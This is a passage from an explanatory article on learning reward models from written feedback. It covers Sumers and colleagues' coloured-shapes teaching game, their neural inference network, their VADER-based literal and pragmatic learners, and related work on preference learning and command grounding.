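# Learning reward models directly from natural language feedback

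## What does it mean to learn a reward from written feedback?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but ordinary tasks rarely come with a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures the task, but the robot may then do well by the formula without doing what the designer wanted.

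Researchers try to learn the reward function from people, who can demonstrate the task, give scores, choose between two attempts or write a comment. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that might recharge in the living room or the kitchen. An owner who prefers the living room might say "Great job" on finding the robot there, or "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" on finding it in the kitchen. Neither comment contains a number or a command, but a listener who knows where the robot was can infer the same preference from both. Learning a reward from written feedback means getting a machine to make that inference well enough that the robot behaves properly in a house it has never been in.

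### A game with a hidden reward

Sumers and colleagues (AAAI 2021) built a two-player online game to collect real feedback of this kind. The learner steers a robot with the arrow keys to pick up coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner sees the shapes and their colours but not the points. The teacher sees the points as well but cannot control the robot. In each episode, the learner has 8 seconds to collect objects, and then the teacher has unlimited time to send chat messages. The next episode uses a new level with different objects.

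Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play in teacher-learner pairs. The 104 pairs played 10 episodes each. Both members of a pair earned the same bonus, based on the learner's score, so the teacher had a reason to teach well.

Each level has 20 objects, five in each corner, and the learner can reach only one corner in the 8 seconds allowed. It chooses which corner to visit and which of the five objects there to take. Each corner has 31 possible non-empty selections, so each level has 124 across its four corners.

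Colour (pink, blue or yellow) determines the sign of an object's value, and shape (circle, square or triangle) determines its magnitude. In one assignment, for example, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Six ways to assign the colours and six ways to assign the shapes give 36 reward functions, and each teacher received one. The underlying levels were the same for every teacher and only the objects' appearance changed, so scores from different pairs are comparable.

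The experimenters assigned the teachers their preferences, so they know the correct inference for every message in the corpus. This is a large part of the game's value as an experiment. It also makes the game somewhat less realistic, because no teacher was unsure what they wanted or changed their mind halfway through.

Both players saw the score during the feedback phase, so a human learner could pick up something about the reward without reading the feedback. Sumers and colleagues kept the display because it encouraged people to take part, and they acknowledge that it gives human learners an advantage over the artificial learners they tested later.

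### States, features and weights

Such a problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is and what lies around it), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a limit on the number of steps, and the reward function R(s, a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s. A policy picks an action for every state. The best policy maximises the total reward still to come, so it will choose an action with a low immediate reward if that action leads to enough reward later. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written τ. In the game, a trajectory corresponds to one of the 124 combinations.

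In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives R's output as it learns. Here, only the teacher knows R. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), the agent takes an action at each step and earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, but observes only text. Its goal is still to maximise the reward.

A learner that had to guess a separate value for every state and action would get almost nothing out of a single comment. Features solve this. A feature is a property that can carry reward, such as "pink square", and φ(s, a) is a list of ones and zeros recording which features are present when the agent takes action a in state s. Sumers and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the features:

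R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The dot stands for multiplying each entry of φ by its weight in w and adding up the results. The vector w is the latent reward, which the learner has to recover. For a whole trajectory, the learner counts how often each feature occurs and applies the same weights to the counts. If pink squares have weight 9 and pink triangles weight 2, a robot that takes two pink squares and one pink triangle earns 9 + 9 + 2 = 20. Once the learner has a good estimate of w, it can rank all 124 combinations on a level it has never played, so a comment about one episode can improve the next.

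The learner is never certain about the weights w, so it keeps a probability distribution over them. In each episode, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and takes the combination that would be best if those weights were right. It then receives a message u and uses the message and the trajectory to update the distribution. It is trying to compute P(w | u), the probability of the weights given the message.

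The choice of features determines how restrictive the linear form is. In the game, a change of shape that raises the value of a positive object lowers the value of a negative one, so adding separate weights for colour and shape cannot give the right value for every object. The linear form works if each of the nine colour-and-shape combinations gets its own weight, though that weight is still an average, since one pink square may be worth 8 and another 10.

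*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still models a robot's reward as a linear combination of state features, but it also learns which features to use. Spoken or written corrections specify which features matter, and demonstrations set the weights. Christiano and colleagues instead dropped hand-designed features and used a deep neural network to assign rewards to observations and actions.

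### Comparisons and comments

The established way to learn a reward from people is preference-based learning, which uses no words. A person looks at two trajectories, or two responses from a language model, and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward network to their choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests, relates rewards to choices: P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), where R is the total reward over a clip. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A comparison carries at most one bit of information because it has only two possible outcomes.

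In practice a comparison often carries less than one bit. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) defines the information gained from a query as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's reward. That remaining uncertainty is zero only if the person always answers consistently. If someone picks the better clip 90% of the time, the gain cannot exceed about 0.53 bits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who do not attend to the relevant evidence. In that model, labels given without any attention contain no information about which option is better, however many a developer collects.

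Allowing a third answer, "about equal", raises the maximum information per comparison a little, to about 1.6 bits. In simulations with 100 artificial users, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) found that using these responses improved learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

A written comment has no fixed limit on how much information it can carry, because the writer chooses among a great many possible sentences. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm in a kitchen. Someone who writes "move farther from the stove" prefers a trajectory that keeps its distance. The person could have asked for more speed or a higher arm instead, so the comment also suggests that distance from the stove was the most important thing to fix. *Expanding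 the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places text between scores and demonstrations. Text carries more information than a score, since it can locate an error or suggest a remedy, and it is easier to produce than a full demonstration.

With the coloured shapes, suppose a learner knows that one of the 36 reward functions applies and considers them equally likely. Identifying the right one takes about 5.2 bits, so the learner could need six two-way comparisons, even from a faultless teacher. One teacher in the corpus wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued." If that means blue squares are the most valuable kind, the sentence fixes both the positive colour and the largest shape. That leaves 4 of the 36 functions possible, so the sentence provides about 3.2 bits.

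But "Not a good move", also from the corpus, is about as informative as a thumbs-down. Text can be more informative than a click, depending on what the person writes and whether the learner can use it.

### Three forms of feedback

Sumers and colleagues sort comments into three forms, which they take from research on how human teachers respond to pupils.

Evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent" or "Not a good move," judges what the learner did. Neither message mentions an object, so learning from either one requires knowing which objects the robot had just collected.

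Imperative feedback concerns what the learner should have done. "Top left would have been better" refers to a trajectory the learner did not take, so the learner needs information about what was in the top left corner of that level.

Descriptive feedback is about the features themselves. "I think Yellow is bad" applies to yellow objects anywhere, and a learner could use it without having seen the episode. Educational research generally finds this form the most effective with human pupils. But it is also the most varied, including explanations and problem-solving strategies as well as plain statements of value.

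Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. The shares total more than 100% because a teacher could send several messages after one episode. They are estimates, because Sumers and colleagues used an automatic classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled messages from pilot runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed and wrong labels into one measure, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

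Imperatives appear in only around 60 of the 1,040 episodes, probably in large part because of the game. Listing the best set of objects in a chat message is laborious, and it is easier to say which shapes are good. A person correcting a robot in a kitchen might find it most natural to say "put it in the top drawer". With so few imperatives, the corpus provides little evidence of how well any method handles them.

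Teachers also shifted from describing the objects towards evaluation as the game went on and learners' scores rose, a pattern educational researchers call scaffolding. The trend reversed on level 6, where learners did badly. So the messages with the most new information tend to come early, when the learner is struggling, and much of the praise comes after trajectories that were already good.

Some learners ignored their teachers, who then vented their frustration in the chat, and some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote about something else. Sumers and colleagues kept these exchanges, reasoning that people write this way when nobody tells them what kind of feedback to give.

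*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same three categories for feedback that need not be verbal. It classes ratings and comparisons as evaluative, demonstrations and corrections as instructional, and judgements about groups of similar states and actions as descriptive.

### Reading a comment and scoring behaviour

In this field, "reward model" can refer to two components. One is a feedback interpreter, which turns a comment into information about the reward. The other learns from the interpreter's output to score behaviour. Only the scoring component is a reward model in the sense used in preference-based learning.

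The interpreter and the reward model are easy to tell apart in *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026). A person watches an agent cross a grid and types a critique. The interpreter, a large language model, receives the critique, the agent's path and the positions of landmarks such as a chair or a clock. It outputs a list of grid squares, each labeled 0 or 1. For example, "Go above the clock" becomes a 1 for the square above the clock. A separate reward model uses these labels to estimate how likely every square on the grid is to be good. The agent plans its next path from those estimates and does not receive the text.

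Errors can enter at either stage. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that "to the left of the lamp is good" may be praise for a step the agent took or advice about one it should take, and an interpreter that misreads the comment will label the wrong squares. Even with correct labels, a reward model can generalise badly to situations that nobody has commented on. When comments from different episodes conflict, the system also needs a rule for weighting them. It is not possible to tell from a poor final score alone which of these went wrong.

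Preference-based learning requires almost no interpretation, since a click is already in the form that training needs. Metz and colleagues also avoided having to interpret language, because they generated all their feedback by computer from the true reward. They used it to train reward models for ten simulated environments. Descriptive feedback generally gave the best results, with exceptions such as a swimming robot that did better with demonstrations. This is some evidence that statements about features are valuable once a system has understood them, but the experiments did not test how hard they are to understand.

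In the coloured-shapes game, by contrast, the scoring component is trivial, since it only multiplies nine weights by feature counts. Nearly all the difficulty is in inferring the weights from messages and combining the evidence from ten episodes, so the game is a good place to compare interpreters.

Sumers and colleagues compared two kinds of interpreter. A direct mapping goes from a message and its context to reward values, without hand-designed steps in between. Their version is the inference network, a small neural network that predicts all nine values at once. An interpreter that uses sentiment decomposition splits a message into how positive it is and which features it is about, then infers the rewards from those two pieces. Their "literal" and "pragmatic" models both work this way.

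The designer of a sentiment system specifies in advance that "good job" refers to the trajectory just completed and that "magenta" is another word for pink. To learn a direct mapping, a model must pick up both from examples, each containing a message, the trajectory it followed and the true reward function. Such examples are hard to collect outside a laboratory, because people do not normally have explicit reward values to record. The 104 pairs produced 1,040 such examples, some with an empty message.

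## How does a neural network turn a message into reward values?

Sumers and colleagues built an inference network that takes a teacher's message and a count of what the learner collected, and outputs a value for each of the nine colour-and-shape combinations. The network is feed-forward, so it computes its output in a single pass and has no memory of earlier episodes. The researchers compare its training to "factory-training" a cleaning robot, which the manufacturer trains on feedback from many people before it adapts to its buyer's preferences.

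### From words to nine numbers

A program first splits the message into tokens, which here are roughly words, and looks up a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, so words with similar implications for the reward tend to end up with similar embeddings.

The network then averages the embeddings. For "pink is good", it adds the three embeddings entry by entry and divides by three. A message of any length therefore becomes 30 numbers, but the average doesn't preserve word order.

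Next, the network appends the feature counts of the trajectory: how many pink squares the learner took, how many pink triangles, and so on. With one count for each colour-and-shape combination, the input x has 30 + 9 = 39 entries. Two more steps turn it into reward values:

h = ReLU(Ax + b)

ŵ = Ch + d

In the first step, each of 128 hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the 39 inputs and adds a constant. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero and leaves positive results unchanged. In the second step, each of the nine outputs is a weighted sum of the 128 hidden values plus a constant. The nine outputs form the vector ŵ, the network's estimate of the teacher's latent reward w.

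The network is very small, with 6,281 adjustable numbers, not counting the embeddings. The hidden layer has 5,120 (39 × 128 weights and 128 constants), and the output layer has 1,161 (128 × 9 weights and 9 constants). The embeddings add 30 for each word in the vocabulary, or 15,000 for a vocabulary of 500 words.

### "Pink is good" and "good job"

The network can interpret "pink is good" without the trajectory. The embedding of "pink" shifts the average in a particular direction, and the later layers can then raise the three outputs for pink objects, whichever objects the learner picked up.

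"Good job" should raise the value of pink squares only if the learner has just taken some, and "bad job" should lower it under the same condition. The network needs a hidden layer because the effect of the words depends on the counts. Without one, each output would be a sum of contributions from the words and from the counts, so praise would raise the same outputs by the same amount after every trajectory.

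Two hidden units are enough to make the effect of praise or criticism depend on one count. Let p be 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and let c be 1 if the learner took a pink square and 0 if not. One unit computes ReLU(c + p − 1), the other computes ReLU(c − p − 1), and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. If the learner took a pink square, the result is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism. Otherwise, it is 0 for both. A trained network may not learn exactly this arrangement, but 128 units are more than enough to do something similar for all nine features.

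Sumers and colleagues checked what their network had learned by giving it different messages with the same trajectory. Colour and shape words changed the rewards for those features, regardless of what the learner had collected. Praise and criticism changed the rewards of the objects in the trajectory. The training examples did not label messages as descriptive or evaluative, so the network had learned the distinction from messages, trajectories and rewards alone. It mishandled negative descriptions such as "pink is bad", which Sumers and colleagues attribute to the word averaging.

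### Preparing the examples

Learners improved during the game, so most of the 1,040 recorded episodes had positive scores, and the mean score was 8.53. A network trained on all of them could have done fairly well without using the message, by assuming that anything the learner picked up was valuable. Sumers and colleagues therefore discarded positive-scoring episodes until there were as many positive as negative ones. This removed almost two thirds of the human data and left 388 episodes from 98 teachers, or about four per teacher, with a mean score of 1.09.

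Another problem was that only about three teachers shared each reward function. If a teacher who liked pink objects always wrote "gj" for "good job", the network might learn that "gj" means pink is valuable.

Sumers and colleagues broke such links by rewriting every episode under all 36 reward functions. Their program swaps the colours and shapes in the feature counts, makes the same swap in the words of the message, and changes the true rewards to match. If a learner took two pink squares and the teacher wrote "pink is good", in one rewritten version the learner took two yellow circles, the teacher wrote "yellow is good", and yellow circles have the value that pink squares had. The message "gj" stays the same in all 36 versions, so by itself it no longer predicts the value of pink.

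The rewriting produces 388 × 36 = 13,968 examples, but they are much less varied than a reader might expect from that total, because swapping colour and shape words adds no new ways of praising or complaining. The procedure also relies on the designers' knowledge of the vocabulary. To replace "magenta" with a word for yellow, the program needs a list of which words stand for which colour. The network never receives that list and still maps text directly to reward, but the list shapes the data it learns from.

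Sumers and colleagues tested the network with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the last. They repeated this with the parts in different roles, which gave ten trained networks. They divided the data by teacher and by reward function, so each network was tested on teachers and reward functions that were both absent from its training. Dividing the 13,968 examples at random would have made the test useless, because rewritten copies of the same episode would have landed in both the training and the test data. If a network trains on eight tenths of the teachers and eight tenths of the reward functions, it sees about 64% of the examples, or roughly 8,900.

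The new teachers are probably the harder part of this test, because they may use words and abbreviations that never occurred in training. An unseen reward function is mostly a new combination of familiar assignments, since all 36 functions use the same three colours and three shapes.

Sumers and colleagues trained the network with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a sample of examples. They stopped training when the error on the ninth part began to rise, a sign that the network was starting to memorise its examples. They also used weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero and is usually used to limit memorisation too.

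### Why the outputs are averages

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is the squared error on the true reward:

L = Σₖ (ŵₖ − wₖ)²

The sum runs over the nine features. This choice determines what the network's outputs mean when a message is ambiguous.

Suppose a message and its trajectory leave two equally likely values for pink squares, 9 and 2. If the network predicts 9, the squared error is 0 half the time and 49 the other half, an average of 24.5. If it predicts 5.5, the squared error is always 12.25, half that average, even though 5.5 is never the correct value.

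The same holds for any set of possibilities. Write W for the true value of a feature and m for its average over all cases with the same message u and trajectory τ, so m = E[W | u, τ]. For any prediction ŵ,

E[(W − ŵ)² | u, τ] = E[(W − m)² | u, τ] + (m − ŵ)²

The cross term disappears because W − m averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when ŵ = m, so the best prediction is the average, m. This is a standard result, and the notes for the university course EECS 70 include a derivation in the same setting. A real network only approximates this average because it has limited data and cannot distinguish two messages with the same average embedding.

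This also shows that a network cannot learn which objects are good from the words "good job" alone. Across the 36 reward functions, each colour-and-shape combination takes each of the nine possible values exactly four times. A network that saw only the words would have to give all nine combinations the same average value, which would not favour any colour or shape. Including the trajectory gives the network a pattern to learn from, because the objects that the learner took before hearing "good job" tended to be good ones.

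The averages also depend on which examples are in the training set. Before positive episodes were discarded to balance the scores, the average value of collected objects was positive even when the message was empty. Balancing brought that average closer to zero, so a positive prediction now depends more on the words.

The learner's target is the probability distribution P(w | u, τ), but the network estimates only its mean, not its spread. An output of 5.5 may come from a message that clearly describes objects of middling value or from one that leaves 2 and 9 equally likely.

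### Earlier work on commands

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) also tried direct regression on true rewards in *From Language to Goals*, but only as an upper bound for their own method, because they considered such regression impossible in practice. Sumers and colleagues could do it because they had assigned the rewards themselves.

In Fu and colleagues' work, a simulated robot in a house receives a command such as "go to the fruit bowl". A recurrent network, which processes words in order, turns the command into a list of 32 numbers. An image network turns the robot's view in four directions into a second list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and maps the result to a single number, the reward for what the robot currently sees. For the fruit-bowl command, a good reward function could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which would work in any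 house, while a direct mapping from commands to movements would need a different route for every floor plan.

The network was trained on ten demonstrations per task using inverse reinforcement learning. At each step, a planner works out the best behaviour under the current rewards. Training then raises the reward for situations that appear more often in the demonstrations than in the planner's behaviour, and lowers it for those that appear less often.

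In houses not in the training data, a planner with a complete map completed 36% of tasks using the learned rewards and 66% using those from the regression on true rewards. A network trained to choose actions directly from the command and the view completed less than 9%. But when a standard trial-and-error learner replaced the planner, it completed only 8% of tasks with the learned rewards and 9% with the regression's, because random exploration hardly ever reached the goal.

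Multiplying the two lists builds the interaction between words and context into the model, whereas the inference network joins its inputs end to end and has to learn the interaction. Fu and colleagues tried both methods in their own model and found no appreciable difference, so the 2021 network's simpler way of combining inputs is unlikely to make it perform worse.

Translating commands into rewards predates these networks. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman et al., 2015) describes a system that learned the translation from demonstrations of commands being carried out. The system produced a goal instead of a fixed series of movements, so it could transfer to a robot with different actions. It used IBM Model 2, a statistical machine translation model rather than a neural network, and treated the reward function as a sentence in another language.

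In *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) compared that approach with neural networks, using 3,047 commands they collected for a robot that moves itself and other objects between coloured rooms. The translation model selected the right reward function for 27% of the commands, a network that ignored word order did so for 36%, and a recurrent network for 80%. Word order matters much more in a command like "Go to door, enter red room, push chair to green room door" than in "great job", so these figures can't be carried over to the coloured-shapes game, even though the inference network also ignores word order.

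Commands also differ from feedback in how long they apply. A command to go to the fruit bowl no longer applies once the robot gets there, and the next command has a new reward function. In the coloured-shapes game, by contrast, the teacher's preferences stay the same for all ten levels. If the teacher writes "pink is good" on the first level and "great job" on the second, both messages are evidence about the same nine weights, so the learner needs a way to combine them.

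### Combining the episodes

The inference network handles one episode at a time, so Sumers and colleagues combine its predictions outside the network. For each feature, the learner keeps a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, which start at 0 and 25. The initial standard deviation is therefore 5, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values that players saw in the practice level.

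After each episode, the learner treats the network's prediction ŵ as a measurement of the true weight, with a fixed noise variance of ½. The new variance v′ and the new mean μ′ follow from

1/v′ = 1/v + 2

μ′ = v′ (μ/v + 2ŵ)

Sumers and colleagues take their update formulas from Murphy's *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (2007). The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the prediction. The more precise of the two gets more weight, as StatLect's *Normal distribution Bayesian estimation* explains. Precision is one divided by the variance. At the start, the learner's belief has a precision of 0.04 and the prediction has a precision of 2, so the prediction gets 50 times as much weight.

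Say the network predicts 6 for pink squares after the first episode and 2 after the second. The mean goes from 0 to 5.88 and then to 3.96, which is almost the plain average of the two predictions. The standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.70 and then to 0.50, and after ten episodes it is 0.22. (Sumers and colleagues print the network's starting value as σ₀ = 25, which would normally mean a standard deviation. But they describe the procedure as comparable to the one for their sentiment models, where 25 is a variance, and the other reading would change these means by only about 2%.)

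Because the noise is fixed, the standard deviation shrinks on this schedule whatever the messages contain, so "ok" reduces it as much as a careful description does. By the second episode, the weight the learner draws for each feature will usually be within about 1.4 points of the current estimate, so the first prediction already strongly influences what the learner does next.

### From small encoders to pretrained models

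This design dates from 2021. The network learned its embeddings from scratch, using only the few hundred episodes that remained after balancing. Sumers and colleagues suggested using pretrained embeddings or a more sophisticated language model, and replacing the feed-forward network with a recurrent one that runs over successive episodes.

Pretrained language models have since replaced such small encoders. They learn from large amounts of general text before being trained on feedback. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, for example, use one as the interpreter that turns critiques into labels for grid squares. The experiments in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* include a code-writing model with 6.1 billion parameters, about a million times as many as the inference network has outside its embeddings. General text contains many uses of "magenta" and "gj", so a pretrained model can treat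 the first as a colour and the second as praise before it has processed any episodes of the game.

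## How does the sentiment-based alternative work?

Sumers and colleagues built most of the knowledge of language into their two sentiment-based learners by hand, as word lists and rules. Both learners reduce a message to a sentiment score and a list of target features, then look for reward weights that would explain the score. The "literal" learner uses only what the teacher wrote, while the "pragmatic" learner adds two rules for what teachers leave unsaid.

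### Scoring the sentiment

Teachers often say several things in one message, such as "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" A program splits each message at full stops, commas, semicolons and exclamation marks, and treats each piece as a separate utterance.

VADER, a sentiment scorer designed for social media, then rates each piece using a word list. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to 4. They dropped items whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

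Five rules adjust these ratings for exclamation marks, capitals, intensifiers such as "extremely", negation and the word "but". The rule for "but" halves the ratings before it and raises those after it by half. On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, compared with 0.888 for a single human rater.

The program adds up the adjusted ratings in an utterance to get a total, x, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The formula appears in the code that Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, provide for a Python language toolkit. Sumers and colleagues multiply the result by 30, so the sentiment ζ is

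ζ = 30x / √(x² + 15)

The only rated word in "Pink squares are good" is "good", so x is 1.9 and ζ is about 13. In "Not a good move", the negation rule multiplies 1.9 by −0.74, so ζ is about −10.

### Finding the target features

VADER does not detect what a comment is about. For that, Sumers and colleagues trained a classifier on their 685 hand-labelled messages. It uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words to label each utterance as evaluative, imperative or descriptive. The label determines how the program fills in f, a list with one entry for each of the nine colour-and-shape combinations:

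f = n(τ) if the utterance is evaluative

f = n(G(u)) if it is imperative

f = I(u) if it is descriptive

Here n counts how often each feature occurs. For "good job", the program counts the objects in the trajectory τ the learner just completed. For an imperative, G(u) is the set of actions the utterance u refers to, and the program counts the features of those actions. For a descriptive comment, I(u) has a 1 for each feature the teacher names and a 0 for the rest.

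G is usually hard to build because it has to connect free text to particular actions. Sumers and colleagues could keep it simple because every imperative in their data referred to a cluster of objects. Their program uses a text pattern to find the corner in "Top left would have been better", then counts all five objects there. If the teacher meant only two of them, the other three still get the same credit. The score also doesn't account for the comparison. This comment has a sentiment of +17 even if the corner is worth −5 and is only better than a trajectory worth −20.

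Similar patterns handle descriptive comments and treat "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet" as the same colour. The comment "I think Yellow is bad" targets all three kinds of yellow object.

Finally, the program divides f by the sum of its entries so that they add up to 1. Sumers and colleagues do this to give the three forms equal weight. This also makes f · w the average value of the targeted objects, not their combined value. "Good job" therefore produces the same f after a trajectory with one pink square as after one with five, so the learner can't tell from the praise whether it should have collected more.

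### Fitting weights to the sentiment

The learner now has a sentiment and a target, and it assumes that they are related by

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²)

The teacher's sentiment is the average value of the objects in question plus random noise with variance σ², which Sumers and colleagues set to ½. This regression resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that it chooses rewards to explain someone's tone rather than their behaviour.

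The learner's belief about w is a normal distribution with a mean μ for each weight and a table Σ of variances and covariances. A covariance records how uncertainty about one weight is tied to uncertainty about another. At the start, every mean is 0, every variance is 25 and every covariance is 0. Each utterance changes the belief in three steps:

k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²)

μ′ = μ + k(ζ − f · μ)

Σ′ = Σ − k(Σf)ᵀ

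The term ζ − f · μ is the surprise, the difference between the sentiment the teacher expressed and the sentiment the learner expected. The vector k determines how much each weight changes in response. If the weights are uncorrelated, each weight's change is proportional to its entry in f multiplied by its variance, so a weight changes more when its feature is more prominent in the target or when the learner is less sure of the weight.

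Suppose the teacher's first message is "Pink squares are good", with a sentiment of 13. The only nonzero entry in f is for pink squares, so k for that weight is 25 / 25.5, or 0.98. The learner predicted a sentiment of 0, so the surprise is 13. The pink-square weight rises to about 12.7, and its variance falls from 25 to 0.49.

In the next episode the learner takes three pink squares and two yellow circles, and the teacher writes "Good job", again with a sentiment of 13. Now f is 0.6 for pink squares and 0.4 for yellow circles. Given its current weights, the learner expects a sentiment of 0.6 × 12.7 + 0.4 × 0, or about 7.6, so the surprise is about 5.4. The learner is already fairly sure about pink squares and knows nothing about yellow circles:

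| Feature | Share of target | Variance before | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink square | 0.6 | 0.49 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Yellow circle | 0.4 | 25 | 0 | 11.4 |

The yellow-circle weight changes 34 times as much as the pink-square weight, although the learner took fewer yellow circles than pink squares, because the regression assigns the unexplained part of the praise to the feature whose weight has the most room to change.

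If "Good job" had come first, no earlier message would have favoured either feature, so the weights would have risen in proportion to the counts, to 14.4 for pink squares and 9.6 for yellow circles. "Pink squares are good" would then have changed them to 13.1 and 11.4, the same values as before. The order of the messages makes no difference because the covariances preserve the link between the two weights. When the second message slightly lowers the weight for pink squares, the weight for yellow circles rises to account for the earlier praise.

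The inference network has no such mechanism, because it interprets a message without using the learner's existing beliefs, and the later update treats each weight separately.

Dividing praise this way works well if the teacher is reacting to the average object. In the example, the result is probably wrong, because a teacher who likes pink squares could easily write "Good job" for three of them and overlook two worthless yellow circles. The regression can account for stronger praise than expected only by treating the less familiar objects as valuable too.

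Sumers and colleagues mention a different theory of teaching, in which the teacher responds to the preferences the learner's choice seems to reveal. "Good job" would then also be evidence about the objects the learner could have taken but didn't, whereas their regression uses only the objects the learner took.

A weight of 12.7 is also outside the game's range of −10 to 10. This is a fairly minor problem, because the learner chooses the best combination of objects, and scaling all the weights equally does not change which combination is best. A more serious problem is that the strength of a word may not match the value of an object. "Pink triangles are great" has a sentiment of 19 and "Pink squares are good" has 13, even if the squares are worth 9 points and the triangles 2.

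### What the pragmatic learner adds

The pragmatic learner draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on how people convey more than their words mean. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implies, without saying so, that the garage is open, because the answer would be pointless if it were closed. Grice calls such an implied meaning an implicature. He explains it by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate, which involves following four groups of maxims. Quantity concerns giving enough information and not too much, Quality concerns truth, Relation is the single maxim "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity and brevity.

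Sumers and colleagues take from Quantity the idea that speakers prefer to be economical. Their teachers often wrote just "top left" or "pink circles", without "is good". VADER finds no sentiment in "pink circles", so the literal learner receives a score of 0. The regression treats this 0 as a measurement, as precise as any other, that pink circles are worth nothing, rather than as missing information. The pragmatic learner replaces a neutral score with +15, which is mildly positive on a scale that runs to 30 but slightly higher than the 13 for "good".

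In the example "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!", the first piece raises the weights of all three kinds of pink object to about 12.3. The second piece has no sentiment word. If the classifier labels it descriptive, the literal learner treats it as evidence that squares are worth 0 on average. Pink squares then fall to 9.3 and pink circles rise to 13.6, so the learner ranks pink circles above pink squares even though the feedback was to go for the squares. If the second piece instead has a sentiment of +15, pink squares rise to about 20 and pink circles fall to 8.7.

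Some teachers in the corpus made irrelevant remarks, but the classifier has no category for these and must give every utterance one of the three forms. If it labels a neutral irrelevant remark evaluative, the rule makes the pragmatic learner count the remark as praise for whatever the learner has just collected.

The second addition concerns features that the teacher does not mention. Sumers and colleagues base it on Relation, reasoning that if teachers say what is relevant, the features they leave out are not useful for the decision. After each normal update, the pragmatic learner makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for all the features that the first did not target. For example, after "Pink squares are good", the learner lowers the weights of the other eight kinds of object.

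Sumers and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual decay but do not state how much weight the second update has. With the noise variance of ½ and an equal share for each of the eight features, a single message would move all eight from 0 to about −26, which is too abrupt for a gradual decay. The actual update is presumably weaker.

Grice's maxim of Relation alone would support a weaker rule. If an unmentioned feature is irrelevant to the decision, its weight should stay near 0, whereas a target of −30 makes the learner avoid it. The rule is closer to another of Grice's examples, in which a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and praises only the pupil's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know that the reader wants to hear about it. Grice explains this case by the maxim of Quantity,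 since the letter gives less information than the reader needs.

In the coloured-shapes game, the pragmatic learner is often correct to lower its estimates of colours the teacher doesn't mention. A teacher who has found the positive colour has little reason to praise the others, and most of the remaining objects are worth little or do harm. But the learner applies the same rule to criticism. After "Yellow is bad", it lowers pink and blue as well, whereas a human listener would probably think better of them.

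People can also cancel an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a speaker who mentions a nearby filling station and adds, "but I don't know whether it is open". In the game, a teacher might write "Pink squares are one good kind", which suggests there are others. A human learner would keep an open mind about blue circles, but the pragmatic learner still lowers its estimate of their value.

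In Grice's account, a listener works out each implicature from what the speaker knows and wants. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often model pragmatics as this kind of reasoning about how a speaker would choose words, and that they took a shortcut instead. Their two rules are fixed constants, but the pragmatic learner that used them still did better than the literal one with live teachers.

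### How much the designers supply

Unlike the inference network, the sentiment learners need no messages paired with true reward weights, but the designers have to provide other things instead.

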